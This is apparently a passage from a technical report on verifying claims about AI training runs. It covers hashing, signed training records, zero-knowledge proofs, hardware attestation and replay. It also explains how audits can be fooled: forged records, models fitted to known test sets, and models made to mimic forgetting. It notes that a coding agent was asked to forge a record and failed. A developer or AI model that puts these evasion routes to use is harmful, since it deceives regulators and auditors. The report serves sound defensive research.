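To let a verifier search for particular texts, the program also hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in the data. It uses a rolling hash, which can update the previous result instead of starting again. Take the tokens 4, 7, 2 and 5, with L = 3, a base of 10 and the prime 101:

4, 7, 2: 4 × 100 + 7 × 10 + 2 = 472 = 68 (mod 101)  
7, 2, 5: (68 − 4 × 100) × 10 + 5 = −3,315 = 18 (mod 101)

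Calculating the second hash directly gives the same result, because 725 is also 18 modulo 101. The real prime is much larger.

With these hashes, a verifier can look for evidence that a text was used or check that it appears nowhere in the record. For T, they improve on a Merkle tree of whole documents, which would miss a test question copied into a longer web page. The rolling hash finds the copied passage if it has at least L tokens, but it does not detect a reworded question.

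For 15 trillion tokens, the search covers about 15 trillion hashes, or 120 terabytes at eight bytes each. The verifier can check the record as it arrives with a constant amount of memory, so it doesn't have to store all the hashes. For faster searches, Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard keeps the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an entry but occasionally reports one that isn't there.

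A search of the record won't find T if the developer trained on T but recorded another batch. The verifier then has to rely on the random replays to catch the false step.

### Measured costs and detection rates

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model, split between two Nvidia H100 GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long with the system as without it and needed at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. In a short test with a 100-million-parameter model, the training error was identical with and without the system. Most of the extra time went into writing the record and copying the optimiser state to ordinary memory in case the program has to repeat the step.

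If the overhead were the same for the 70-billion-parameter run, it would add about 840,000 chip-hours, which is in the range measured for training in TEEs. But nobody has tested the system on thousands of GPUs.

They also replaced, added or removed training texts without changing the record. The system almost always detected these changes once they were as frequent as in poisoning attacks known to work. Unlike the memory test of Choi and colleagues, it reliably detected undeclared additions.

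In these tests, the altered texts were spread evenly over the run, so many steps were false. If 1 per cent of steps are repeated, the chance that none of k false steps is caught is 0.99^k, and it takes 459 false steps to bring that chance down to 1 per cent. A developer that trained on all of T in a single undeclared step would go undetected 99 per cent of the time. The developer can't keep retrying until it gets lucky, because each run has to use a number registered in advance and an abandoned run counts as a failure.

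### The soundness theorem and the program it relies on

Liu and Sharma prove an upper limit on the chance that a record with k false steps passes:

chance of acceptance ≤ ε^k, with ε = 1 − p × g/N

(leaving out a negligible term for broken cryptography). p is the share of steps the program repeats, N is the number of weights, and g is the smallest number of weights a change can affect while leaving the sketch unchanged.

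The limit is much weaker than 0.99^k because it covers changes designed to leave the sketch unchanged. When the program repeats a step, it compares the sketch and the full optimiser state but only one randomly chosen weight. For a model with 2 billion weights, if g is 100 and p is 1 per cent, ε is 1 − 5 × 10^−10. Even with 100,000 false steps, the theorem only guarantees that the chance of acceptance is below 99.995 per cent.

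So the theorem offers almost no protection in the worst case, and support for the sketch comes mainly from experiments. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model so that its answers changed but its sketch didn't. The check detected all the altered models they report.

The theorem also assumes that the recording program does what it should. Liu and Sharma's proof allows for a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which could prove this to an outsider. To keep the overhead low, their working version instead uses an obfuscated program, whose code is deliberately hard to understand. It runs on the developer's machine and contains the secrets it needs to sign the record. They assume the developer can't copy, change or imitate the program.

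That is a strong assumption about someone who controls the machine and has a reason to cheat. A developer that extracted the signing secrets could write a complete false record with valid signatures, without making the sketches or running the random replays. Only the difficulty of reading the code protects these secrets, whereas a TEE would protect them with hardware. The program also shares a Python environment with the developer's own code, and Liu and Sharma describe their safeguards against tampering there as best-effort.

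The software had no professional security audit. In a small test, Kimi K3, an AI model working as a coding agent, was given the software and asked to produce a valid record that concealed some of the training data, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. This shows that the protection isn't trivial to break, but a large developer could assign a team of specialists and many stronger agents to the task for months.

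The verifier also needs the starting weights, because the system does not establish where they came from. The developer in the running example would have to generate them from a public seed. For a research leaderboard, where cheating brings limited rewards, the obfuscated program may be enough protection. A regulator could ask the developer to run the program inside a TEE on machines guarded by an independent party, but would then again be relying on the hardware and the guards.

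## Why valid evidence can accompany a false claim

A developer's claim can be false even when the hardware is sound, the guards are honest and every check passes, because a check establishes a narrower statement than the one people rely on. A proof of training, for example, establishes that certain weights follow from earlier weights and a committed batch by a fixed procedure. It does not show what the batch contained, where the first weights came from, what the developer's other chips were doing or how the finished model behaves. Zero-knowledge proofs, attestation and replay can establish where the first weights came from, but the other questions need different evidence.

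### What a hash of the data leaves open

The published root of dataset D fixes every token and label stored in it, whether or not the labels are true. Suppose again that a larger model wrote 5 trillion of D's 15 trillion tokens, which brings the total computation above 10^25 operations, and that the developer labelled this text as web pages. Every training step would still pass verification, and the evidence would not reveal the extra computation.

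Someone therefore has to inspect the data. An auditor can read a random sample or, if D has to stay private, ask the developer to run a search function on it and prove the result, as in ZKAudit. As Allen and colleagues describe it, the developer commits to the data before auditors choose their functions, so it can't tailor the data to those functions. If D's documents are of similar length, a sample of 100 would include about 33 that the model wrote, but the auditor would still have to recognise them. The auditor could start by looking up the supposed web pages in an independent archive.

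Proofs, attestations and replays cannot establish that a label is true. At most, they can confirm that someone the verifier trusts, such as a publisher, signed the label.

### Starting weights from an earlier run

In the running example, the developer could first train a model on test set T and other undeclared text, then use the resulting weights to start the declared run. T would be absent from D, and every recorded step would be correct. But the claim that training began from random weights would be false, and so would the conclusion that the model never saw T.

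A public seed closes this gap. If the architecture is secret, a proof or attestation that a program generated the initial weights from the seed can close it instead. The check should also cover the optimiser state, and Liu and Sharma assume that their verifier has both the initial weights and this state. AdamW updates each weight partly according to an average of past gradients, which should be zero at the start. A developer that started it at other values could push the weights in a direction unrelated to the first batches.

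An earlier model can also influence a new one by writing or selecting its training data, D. Checking the seed doesn't detect this, so the verifier still has to inspect D.

### Runs that nobody declared

A treaty body may want to know that a developer has trained no model with more than 10^25 operations. Perfect evidence about a declared training run can't show this, because the developer may have trained another model without declaring it. The only way to rule out a large hidden run is to account for the chips that could have performed it.

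*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method it calls compute accounting. The operator of a data centre shows how its chips were used, accounting for enough of their time that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The evidence can be positive, such as a partial replay of a declared job, or negative, such as proof that the connections between certain chips are too slow for a large training run.

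Suppose the developer in the example had its 16,384 GPUs for 30 days, or 11.8 million chip-hours. The declared run accounts for 4.4 million of them, which leaves 7.4 million. At full speed, 10^25 operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours, so the developer would have to account for at least 4.6 million more to rule out an undeclared run of that size.

A developer could hide some computation even within the explained hours. Chips often repeat part of the forward pass during training to save memory, which adds operations. Repeating the whole forward pass would add a third to the declared run, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations. A developer that falsely claimed to do this could hide about a fifth of a 10^25-operation run.

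Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for finding hidden runs:

- Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory.
- The developer keeps a training record that explains every saved copy.
- Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and look for copies that match no declared run.
- Governments track chips from the factory, so nobody can build up a secret stock.

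If a hidden run used 1 per cent of the chips and each of those had saved at least one copy, inspecting 459 random chips would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used. Using fewer chips makes a run harder to find but also slower. A run of 10^25 operations would take almost five years on 1 per cent of the example's GPUs at 40 per cent utilisation.

Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the security features the system needs, and that governments may be unable to find them. The system can therefore detect only runs too large to be done on these chips. Even if every chip were accounted for, small runs would go undetected. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model once on all 5 million tokens of T, for example, would take only about 1.5 chip-hours. The defence is to require that the model customers use match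 the committed final weights of the declared run.

Attested firmware can make chip logs more trustworthy, but none of the three techniques can detect a chip that the verifier doesn't know about.

### An honest run can produce a bad model

The developer could also train exactly as declared and end up with an unsafe model. If D contained detailed instructions for making weapons, the model might repeat them. A proof of every training step would confirm only how the model was trained, so someone would still have to test it to find out how it behaves.

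A proof of a good test result can mislead too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies protocols that certify a property such as accuracy or fairness while keeping the model and its training data secret. The paper assumes a malicious provider, who can choose any training data and any weights, and an auditor who follows the protocol. Its example is an insurer that saves money by rejecting claims and must pass an accuracy audit before it can use a model to do so.

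In many of these protocols, the auditor first sends the test data or names a public test set. The provider then commits to its model and, in some cases, its training data, and proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test. The proof is sound, but it shows only that the model passes on that particular test set. The auditor wants to know whether the model would also pass on fresh cases of the same kind.

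A provider that knows the audit data in advance can build a training set from which an honestly trained model learns to do well on that data and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and less than 30 per cent on new data from the same source. In other experiments, models with almost no measured unfairness on the audit data were close to maximally unfair on new data. Some attacks worked even when the provider knew only part of the audit data.

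Asking for a proof of training as well doesn't help, because the provider trained the model honestly and the fault is in the data. Comparing the training data with the audit data didn't help either, because the forged datasets passed two common statistical tests. Luck and colleagues prove that a provider can always construct a dataset that passes one of them, the test that compares averages.

The main experiments used decision trees and six public datasets of personal records, such as credit and employment data. The results for neural networks are preliminary, and there are none for large language models. But any type of model can perform differently on one test set than on fresh cases, and a developer that trained on T would exploit that difference.

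### Which protocols were vulnerable

Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier protocols and found six at least partly vulnerable. The most important factor was whether the provider had to commit before it saw the audit data. Many of the papers don't specify when the provider sees that data.

| Protocol | Property | Vulnerable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | fairness | yes | the provider chooses the data for the check |
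| P2NIA | fairness | yes | the provider supplies the data for the check |
| Confidential-DPproof | privacy | yes | the provider chooses the training data |
| Zhang and others' proofs for decision trees | accuracy | with public test data | the provider can know the test in advance |
| zkCNN | accuracy | with public test data | the provider can know the test in advance |
| ezDPS | accuracy | with public test data | the provider can know the test in advance |
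| Kang and others' proofs for neural networks | accuracy | no | the provider commits before the client reveals the test |
| OATH | fairness | no | checks continue on customers' queries |
| FairProof | fairness | no | each customer gets a separate certificate |

The three protocols that resist the attack still guarantee the model's behavior only on the audit set or on queries customers had already sent. P2NIA doesn't use cryptography to prove that the answers it reports came from the model. Luck and colleagues say they aren't claiming to have found a technical flaw in the cryptography that other protocols use.

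### Commit, sample, prove

The repair changes the order of events:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test data at random.
3. The provider proves how the committed model performs on them.

The provider can no longer fit the model to the test, so the result says something about cases outside it. Suppose that the auditor wants an error rate of at most t. It draws n cases and accepts the model if the measured error is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. The probability of accepting a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ is then at most

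2e^(−2nδ²)

plus a small allowance for a failure of the cryptography. The same formula limits the chance of rejecting a model that meets the target.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, an auditor might want an error rate of at most 20 per cent on a certain kind of question. With 10,000 fresh questions and a margin of 2 percentage points, the model passes if it gets at most 22 per cent of them wrong. The auditor can then conclude that the true rate is at most 24 per cent, because a worse model would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of passing. Halving the margin would require 40,000 questions. If the developer knew T before training, its score on T doesn't support such a conclusion.

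The repair works with existing proof systems. Luck and colleagues explain that the proofs for decision trees, zkCNN and ezDPS can all serve as the third step. The main burden is that the auditor needs new questions for each audit, because the questions usually become known during it. The auditor could instead use further cryptography to keep the questions hidden, or keep testing the model on customers' queries. The auditor should also limit the number of attempts, because a developer that submitted 100 different bad models, each against fresh questions, would have up to about a 6.5 per cent chance of getting one accepted.

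Timing matters in the same way for replay. If the provider in Su and colleagues' scheme saw the selected intervals before committing to its saved states, it could correct those intervals and leave the rest false.

### What the repaired audit still misses

The formula applies to cases like the ones the auditor draws. If a backdoor responds to one question in a million, 10,000 random questions have only a 1 per cent chance of including one that triggers it. People who try to misuse a model also choose their questions deliberately, so the average result on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to what they could get from it. Testers who search for failures can find more of them but can't show that none remain.

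Privacy is harder to certify because no set of test questions measures it directly. In differentially private training, the developer adds random noise so that the finished model depends very little on any one record. Xia and colleagues describe how a proof can show that the developer limited each record's gradient and added the declared noise at every training step. But the privacy guarantee assumes that each person appears only once in the data. If the data includes several copies of someone's record, that person has less protection, even though the proof is still valid.

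Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records, so the provider could prove that each record has a different signer. They leave an efficient version and a proof of its security to later work.

### Training without an item and still learning from it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, for instance after someone invokes the right to erasure in European privacy law. Exact unlearning means retraining from scratch without the data. For the model in the example, each request would take another 4.4 million chip-hours. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, which takes far less computation.

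Suppose that T turns out to have been in D, and the developer says it has removed T's influence. It produces a valid training record in which T never appears. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed why this isn't enough. Each training step uses the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. For a single weight, a batch containing a question from T might have gradients of 0.6 and 0.2, and another batch might have 0.3 and 0.5:

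(0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4  
(0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4

Both batches move the weight by the same amount. A developer could keep the old model and write a record in which the second batch replaces the first. Matching every weight in a large model is much harder than matching one, but Thudi and colleagues tested standard models and datasets and found substitute batches that came close enough to pass a replay that allows small differences. They conclude that nobody can prove unlearning from the final weights, or from a record that leads to them. The developer can only show that it followed an unlearning procedure that outsiders can audit.

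Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that a developer who picks the batches can cheat even with a zero-knowledge proof of real retraining. It can look for batches that exclude T but push the weights in nearly the same direction as T did. They propose removing this choice with a verifiable random function, which uses the developer's secret key to turn an input into a random-looking number, along with a proof that the developer calculated it correctly. These numbers decide which records go into each batch.

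If one of 1,024 records is removed and each batch holds 10, a developer who can choose the batches has about 3 × 10^23 to search. With publicly verifiable sampling, the developer must use the roughly 103 batches it is given in each pass through the data. It must also have no choice over the key or the inputs, or it could try many and keep the most convenient. Wang and colleagues show that the sampling makes a close match much less likely, but they don't calculate the remaining probability.

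Random sampling doesn't help if D contains near-copies of the removed data. If web pages that quote the questions in T are still in D, the model can learn from any batch containing one of those pages what it would have learned from T. *zkUnlearner* can detect this by having the developer prove, for each record in a batch, whether its gradient is suspiciously close to that of the removed item. How to handle a similar record is unresolved. It may belong to somebody else who wants it to stay, and people could abuse a rule requiring the removal of similar records to force legitimate data out of a model.

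The tests used very small models. For a neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, proving one step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds on an ordinary computer. Detecting similar records took another 0.62 seconds in a test with a simpler model.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

A verifier could instead test the model itself, but the developer can prepare for that too. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) made image classifiers give answers that looked like forgetting without changing how they processed the images internally. On average, this deceived output-based tests at least 97 per cent of the time. Comparing the internal activity of the old and new models worked better, giving the right verdict in 95 to 99 per cent of cases and rejecting more than 99 per cent of the deceptive models.

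That comparison requires access to both models, as well as software that faithfully reports their internal activity, which a TEE might provide. It shows only that the model now handles the data differently, and the data may still have some influence.

Evidence is weaker when the developer calculates it. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, score a text by how much less likely it is under the new model than under the old one. A large difference between the scores of deleted and retained texts counts as evidence of deletion. None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested provided this evidence while also making the model forget thoroughly, preserving its other abilities and hiding which data had been removed.

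One method trains some models to produce a larger difference. When a user asks a question, the original model generates answers, and a filter rejects those with a suspicious score. The evidence then looks good, even though the developer is still using a model trained on the deleted data.

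## Using the outputs in an admissibility decision

A regulator may receive a valid proof, hardware report and replay log for the same model, and must decide what each may count toward. Engineers who check computers over a network have a similar problem. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides that problem into parts that carry over to training claims. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published the document for information and not as a standard.

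### Separating the check from the decision

Birkholz and colleagues call the device that produces evidence the attester. A verifier compares the evidence with an appraisal policy, a set of rules about what makes evidence valid, and issues a result. The relying party then applies its own policy to the result to decide what to do. For a training claim, the prover is the attester and the decision-maker is the relying party.

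The second policy is necessary because valid evidence may not be enough for a particular use. For example, a company might receive a valid report that a laptop is healthy and still keep the laptop off its network because someone else owns it. This is also why a customer and a treaty body can treat the same attestation differently.

Birkholz and colleagues also specify that, by default, a relying party treats a device as compliant only after receiving a result that satisfies its policy. A regulator can likewise treat a training claim as unsupported, though not as false, until admissible evidence arrives.

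RFC 9334 covers only attestation. The table extends its roles to the other two techniques.

| Role | Hardware report | Zero-knowledge proof | Replay log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | the signed report, with hashes of data and weights | the proof and the commitments it refers to | checkpoints, batch order and settings |
| Reference values | approved hashes of the firmware and training program | the declared procedure and the published roots | the declared procedure, starting weights and tolerance |
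| Who vouches for the method | the chip maker and whoever guards the machines | cryptographers and reviewers of the checking software | whoever measured the differences between honest runs |
| Verifier's result | this program signed these hashes | this statement is true, apart from a tiny chance of error | these intervals lead to the recorded weights, within the tolerance |

The result can reach the decision-maker in two ways. In the passport model, the prover takes its evidence to a verifier once and shows the result to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the decision-maker receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The passport model suits a developer with thousands of customers. The background-check model lets the decision-maker choose the verifier and get an up-to-date answer, which is useful if someone has found a flaw since an earlier check.

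### A procedure in seven steps

The following procedure applies this division to training claims. The separate policies, the default and the use of expiry dates come from RFC 9334. The rules on the order of commitments come from research on audits and sampled proofs, and the requirement for a known error rate comes from research on membership inference. The extension to proofs and logs, the sequence of steps and the four possible decisions are a synthesis of these sources, not an established method.

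1. Write down the exact claim and the purpose for which the evidence would count.
2. List the statement that each output proves.
3. Check that all outputs refer to the same data, run and final weights.
4. Check when each item came into existence and what the developer had committed to by then.
5. Record each check's error rate and every assumption behind it.
6. Admit the evidence, admit it for a limited purpose, ask for more, or refuse it.
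7. Set an expiry date and list the events that would lead to withdrawal.

A verifier can do most of the work in the first four steps. The remaining steps require the decision-maker to judge how much risk is acceptable.

### Stating the claim and what each output proves

In the running example, "T was not in D" could mean either that D contains no exact copy of a test question or that it contains no passage resembling one. A verifier can check a more specific version, "no document in D shares 50 consecutive tokens with T". If the claim is meant to support a benchmark score, it must also include "no training step used text from outside D". The claim about computation must list what counts toward the total, such as fine-tuning, abandoned runs and generating synthetic data.

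The developer can also publish a commitment to the wording before training, as in the sampling design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The developer then can't replace a limit with a more convenient one after seeing how the run went.

An output's name is a poor guide to what the output proves. Xia and colleagues sort zero-knowledge systems for AI by whether the proof certifies an output, the training steps or a property of the training. "Proof of training" can refer to either of the last two. Kaizen's proofs cover the training steps, but a proof from Liang and colleagues' system establishes only the value of an objective, such as prediction error, on certain texts. A regulator that relied on the name could mistakenly count such a proof toward a claim about training data.

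Bicakci gives an example of a narrowly worded statement in a discussion of AI models that help assess grant applications. Attestation can establish that the approved model and scoring rules processed an unaltered application, but not that the assessment was fair or scientifically correct.

### Matching the data, run and weights

Suppose the developer trained two models, one on D and one on D plus T. It could submit a replay log from the first and a proof of the second model's benchmark score. Both would pass verification, and together they would seem to support a false claim.

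To prevent this, the verifier should check that the hashes of the dataset, the starting weights, the completed training record and the final weights match across all the outputs. Not every output will contain all four, but each must share enough of them to connect it to the others. If two outputs use different formats, such as floating-point weights and a fixed-point copy, the developer also has to prove that one came from the other.

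Liu and Sharma build this check into their system. Their verifier receives the training record, a single-use number for the run, the starting state, the final weights and a hash of the procedure. The soundness theorem separately limits the chance of accepting a record whose steps are all correct but whose final weights belong to another model.

Bicakci puts the matching hashes into one signed and timestamped bundle. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) lists evidence binding, tamper detection and non-equivocation as three properties such records should have. Non-equivocation generally means nobody can show conflicting versions of a record to different people. Without it, a developer could give one dataset root to a European regulator and another to an American one.

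### Dates and the order of events

Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to show that evidence is recent. The device can add a timestamp, include a nonce from the verifier, or include an identifier that a central service periodically sends to everyone. A timestamp requires a clock that the verifier trusts, and many TEEs don't contain one. A nonce shows that the device signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce, but the values in the report may be much older.

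For a training claim, the verifier needs both an earliest and a latest possible date. A random number that nobody could have known in advance gives the earliest date, and an entry in a public log gives the latest. The developer in the running example might follow this schedule:

- **1 March:** The developer publishes the root of D and its exact claims.
- **5 March:** A public source releases a random number, and the developer includes it in the first entry of the training record.
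- **20 March:** The developer publishes the final hash of the record and a commitment to the final weights.
- **21 March:** The auditor reveals which steps it will check and sends questions for a new test.

The developer must have written the record between 5 and 20 March, but it could have trained the model in February. If the random number also determines the starting weights, and the developer can show that training began from them, then training can't have started before 5 March either.

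The auditor has to wait until 21 March because a developer who knew earlier which steps and questions the auditor had chosen could correct only those steps, or train the model on the questions. Luck and colleagues report that when one company audits another's model, it typically discloses the test data to the developer, with no mechanism to make the developer finalise the model first. A decision-maker shouldn't admit a score from such an audit as evidence of performance on new questions, even if the proof of the score is valid.

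### Why a test needs a known error rate

Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Researchers have proposed it as evidence for disputes such as copyright lawsuits. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that it is unsuitable, because nobody can put a limit on how often it would wrongly indicate that a developer had trained on a text.

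A simple version of the test says that a model f trained on a text x if its prediction error on x is below some threshold. The false-positive rate is then

Pr(error of f on x < threshold, given that f was trained without x)

To measure this rate, an outsider would have to train many models without x and count how many fall below the threshold. The outsider usually doesn't know the training procedure or the rest of the training data, and training that many large models would cost too much anyway.

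Researchers therefore often test a single model on other texts that it can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues explain why this can give the wrong answer. Suppose that half of all models trained without x would predict x well, but all of them would predict the comparison texts badly. The test would wrongly flag half of the developers who didn't train on x, even though its false-positive rate on the comparison texts would be zero.

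The choice of comparison texts also causes problems. Texts written after the model's training ended mention later dates and events, so they differ from x in ways unrelated to membership. Unpublished drafts of x may be a better comparison, but a model could predict x better than the drafts without having trained on x if it trained on texts that quote or discuss the published version.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests frequently mistake close neighbours of a training example for training examples. They argue that if an auditor presented such a test to a judge or jury, the accused company could discredit the auditor by showing how badly the test performs on these neighbours.

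Zhang and colleagues offer sound alternatives. In one of them, the owner of a text adds a canary, such as a random nine-digit number, before publishing it. Later, someone ranks all the possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the text, its ranking is independent of the owner's random choice, so

false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible canaries and the test accuses the developer if the real one ranks among the top k. With nine digits, N is a billion. If k is 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The owner can also add a statistical watermark to the text, or try to make the model reproduce a long passage from it.

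In the running example, the creators of T could have placed a canary in it. If the 70-billion-parameter model ranked the canary's number near the top, a regulator would have strong evidence that the model had trained on T or on a copy that included the number. A poor ranking wouldn't show that the model hadn't trained on T, because it might have trained on the number without memorising it.

A regulator should not accept an ordinary membership test as proof that a model trained on a text, but could use one as a reason to ask the developer for more evidence. Combining the test with a zero-knowledge proof doesn't solve the problem, because the proof only verifies the model's error on the document. Liang and colleagues' protocol can do that with very high certainty, but the inference from a low error to "the model trained on this document" would still have an unknown error rate.

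### Recording rates and assumptions

The same requirement applies to the three main techniques, but not all of them have a meaningful error rate.

| Output | Known error rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every step | about 2^−100 for a system with 100-bit security | the cryptography holds and the checking software has no serious bugs |
| Proofs of 1,000 random steps | misses a single false step among 940,000 about 99.9% of the time | the developer can't predict or influence the choice of steps |
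| Hardware report | none | nobody has extracted a signing key or tampered with the machines |
| Replay with a tolerance (OVIG) | rejected at most 1.1% of honest steps in tests; none for attacks nobody has tried | the limits suit the model and the hardware |

Whether a hardware report is forged depends on the skill and motive of people with access to the machine, not on chance, so any percentage a regulator was given for the risk of forgery would be invented. The regulator should instead record whom it is relying on, such as the chip maker and the people guarding the machine, and which attacks researchers have demonstrated.

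*ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for proving fair-lending figures to bank examiners, adds the chip maker's supply chain and attestation service to what an examiner has to trust. The record for a proof should name whoever vouches for the dataset. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* leaves the vouching to outside authentication, trusted sources or further proofs.

The decision-maker also needs to know how often a check rejects honest work. Cankaya recommends testing a verification system before use to find its typical false alarms and their causes. The parties should also agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. Under the procedure above, a first mismatch would therefore usually lead to a request for more evidence rather than a refusal.

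Even if the regulator knows a check's error rate, it can't work out how likely an accepted claim is to be false without also knowing what share of the submitted claims are false. Suppose a check passes 5 per cent of false claims and all true ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, 5 false claims and 900 true ones pass, so about 0.6 per cent of the accepted claims are false. If 500 are false, 25 false claims and 500 true ones pass, and the share rises to about 4.8 per cent.

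### Combining two checks

A regulator might ask for two checks of the same statement to reduce the risk of error. The following figures are illustrative. If a false claim passes each check 5 per cent of the time and the checks fail independently, it passes both with probability

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent

Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a failure that affects both checks at once. In the other 98 per cent of cases, each check fails separately with probability 0.03 / 0.98, or about 3.06 per cent. The false claim then passes both with probability

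0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 per cent

That is more than eight times the first figure. A third check with the same weakness would only reduce it to about 2.0 per cent, so removing the shared cause would help the regulator more.

Several shared causes are realistic for training claims:

- **False labels:** A proof and an attested search can both pass when D labels a model's output as web pages.
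- **A stolen key:** Running a replay program inside a TEE adds little protection if the developer can forge reports from that TEE.
- **Faulty software:** Two proofs can both pass wrongly if the verifier checks them with the same flawed program.
- **A small violation:** Sampled proofs and sampled replays are both likely to miss a single false step.

A developer that knows about both checks will look for a method that defeats both, so cheating can also make both fail together. An error rate measured against attackers who faced only one check may then be too low.

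To avoid any "single chain of trust", Cankaya's plan for agreements between rival states would use several simple devices from different supply chains to compute the same hashes and compare the results. For a training claim, a regulator could pair attestation from rented machines with replay on hardware it controls, although any error in D would still affect both.

Outputs can also cover different parts of a claim. Akgül and colleagues suggest using TEEs to control access to data and enforce settings, and zero-knowledge proofs to verify the arithmetic. Using both supports more of the claim, but the error rates don't multiply. If the arithmetic is correct but the data are false, only the TEE could reveal the problem, so with the illustrative 5 per cent rate, the false claim would still pass 5 per cent of the time.

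### Applying the procedure to the running example

The table shows what each technique could contribute to the developer's three claims. The entries for proofs of training steps apply only if someone builds the sampling system, which doesn't yet exist for models of this size.

| Claim | Zero-knowledge proof | Hardware report | Replay log | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a 70-billion-parameter model from random weights on 15 trillion tokens of D | sampled steps followed the procedure and used batches from D | an approved program generated the weights from a public seed and read its data from D | sampled intervals lead to the recorded weights, and the verifier can regenerate the starting weights | evidence about unsampled steps, if there is no hardware report; independent control of the machines, if there is one |
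| T was not in D | a search of D found no matching passage | an approved program searched D and found no matching passage | the recorded batches contain no matching run of tokens | a check for reworded questions; for a benchmark score, evidence that no other text entered the run |
| Used fewer than 10^25 operations | a counter in the sampled proofs stayed below the limit | the training program counted 6.3 × 10^24 operations | the recorded steps add up to 6.3 × 10^24 operations | an account of other runs and of how the developer produced D |

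Suppose the developer rented all its machines from an independent company and submits hardware reports and a replay log whose hashes and dates match. A national regulator that trusts the chip maker and the rental company could admit these as evidence for the first claim. The reports would cover every step, and the log would provide a partial check that doesn't depend on the chip maker's keys.

For the second claim, the regulator could admit the attested search as evidence that D contains no passages copied from T. Because the training program read only D, the regulator could also admit the reports as evidence that the model never trained on such passages. It should state that the search wouldn't have found reworded questions.

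The regulator would have to ask for more evidence on the third claim. Neither the reports nor the log would reveal whether another model had generated part of D, which could bring the total above the limit. The developer would need to show where the text in D came from and account for its other chips.

A treaty body that distrusts the chip maker might refuse the hardware reports. The replay log alone would be reasonable evidence about most of the run but poor evidence about T, which could fit into a single step. The treaty body could therefore admit the log only to estimate the computation in the declared run.

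The verifier's results can support such graded decisions. The IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026) has four levels for each property the verifier assesses: affirming, warning, contraindicated and none. It was still a draft standard at the end of October 2026, according to the IETF's list of documents in progress, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a message format that uses these levels and records the context of the appraisal, so an auditor can later see what the appraisal was based on.

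### Expiry and withdrawal

The facts about a finished training run don't change, but the evidence for them can lose its value if someone extracts a signing key, finds a bug in a proof system or discovers how to fool a replay method. In RFC 9334, the verifier can give a result an expiry date, and the relying party can set its own maximum age for results. Expiry matters most in the passport model, because a customer who sees an old result may never contact the verifier.

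For a training claim, the decision-maker could schedule a review every year and whenever the developer changes the model. It should also withdraw evidence early if a recorded assumption fails, with the response depending on which one failed.

| Failure | Immediate response | How the developer could restore the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone extracts a hardware key | suspend every report that depends on it | provide a replay log or other evidence that doesn't use the key |
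| Researchers find a flaw in a proof system | suspend the affected proofs and check them again with corrected software, if that is enough | produce new proofs from the stored weights and data |
| A new attack defeats a replay method | suspend results that the attack could have produced | let the verifier replay the stored checkpoints with a better method |

Birkholz and colleagues tell verifiers to check whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind a report. This check may not catch forgeries like those in *TEE.fail*, so the decision-maker also has to follow security research or pay someone to do so.

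A public log can limit the damage from a practical attack, because the attack can't have produced a report that was logged before it existed. But somebody may have used the attack before researchers disclosed it, so the decision-maker should be cautious about reports from the months or years before the disclosure.

The developer can restore evidence only if it has kept the material behind the hashes, because a hash of a deleted checkpoint doesn't help anyone replay the run. The decision-maker should therefore require the developer to store selected checkpoints and the corresponding data for as long as the decision is in force.

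A regulator also needs to find every decision that a failure affects. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes hashing all the evidence behind an authorisation into a single fingerprint, tied to a version of the policy, so that later reviewers can establish what the decision-maker knew at the time. If the record also lists each assumption, a regulator that learns of a stolen key can search for every decision that relied on it.

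If the output supporting a claim is withdrawn, the claim returns to its default status of unsupported. A decision based on two outputs might still stand if one is withdrawn, but the regulator has to reassess the remaining risk. In the illustrative calculation, losing one of the two checks would raise a false claim's chance of passing from 2.1 to 5 per cent.

### The risk of giving weak evidence authority

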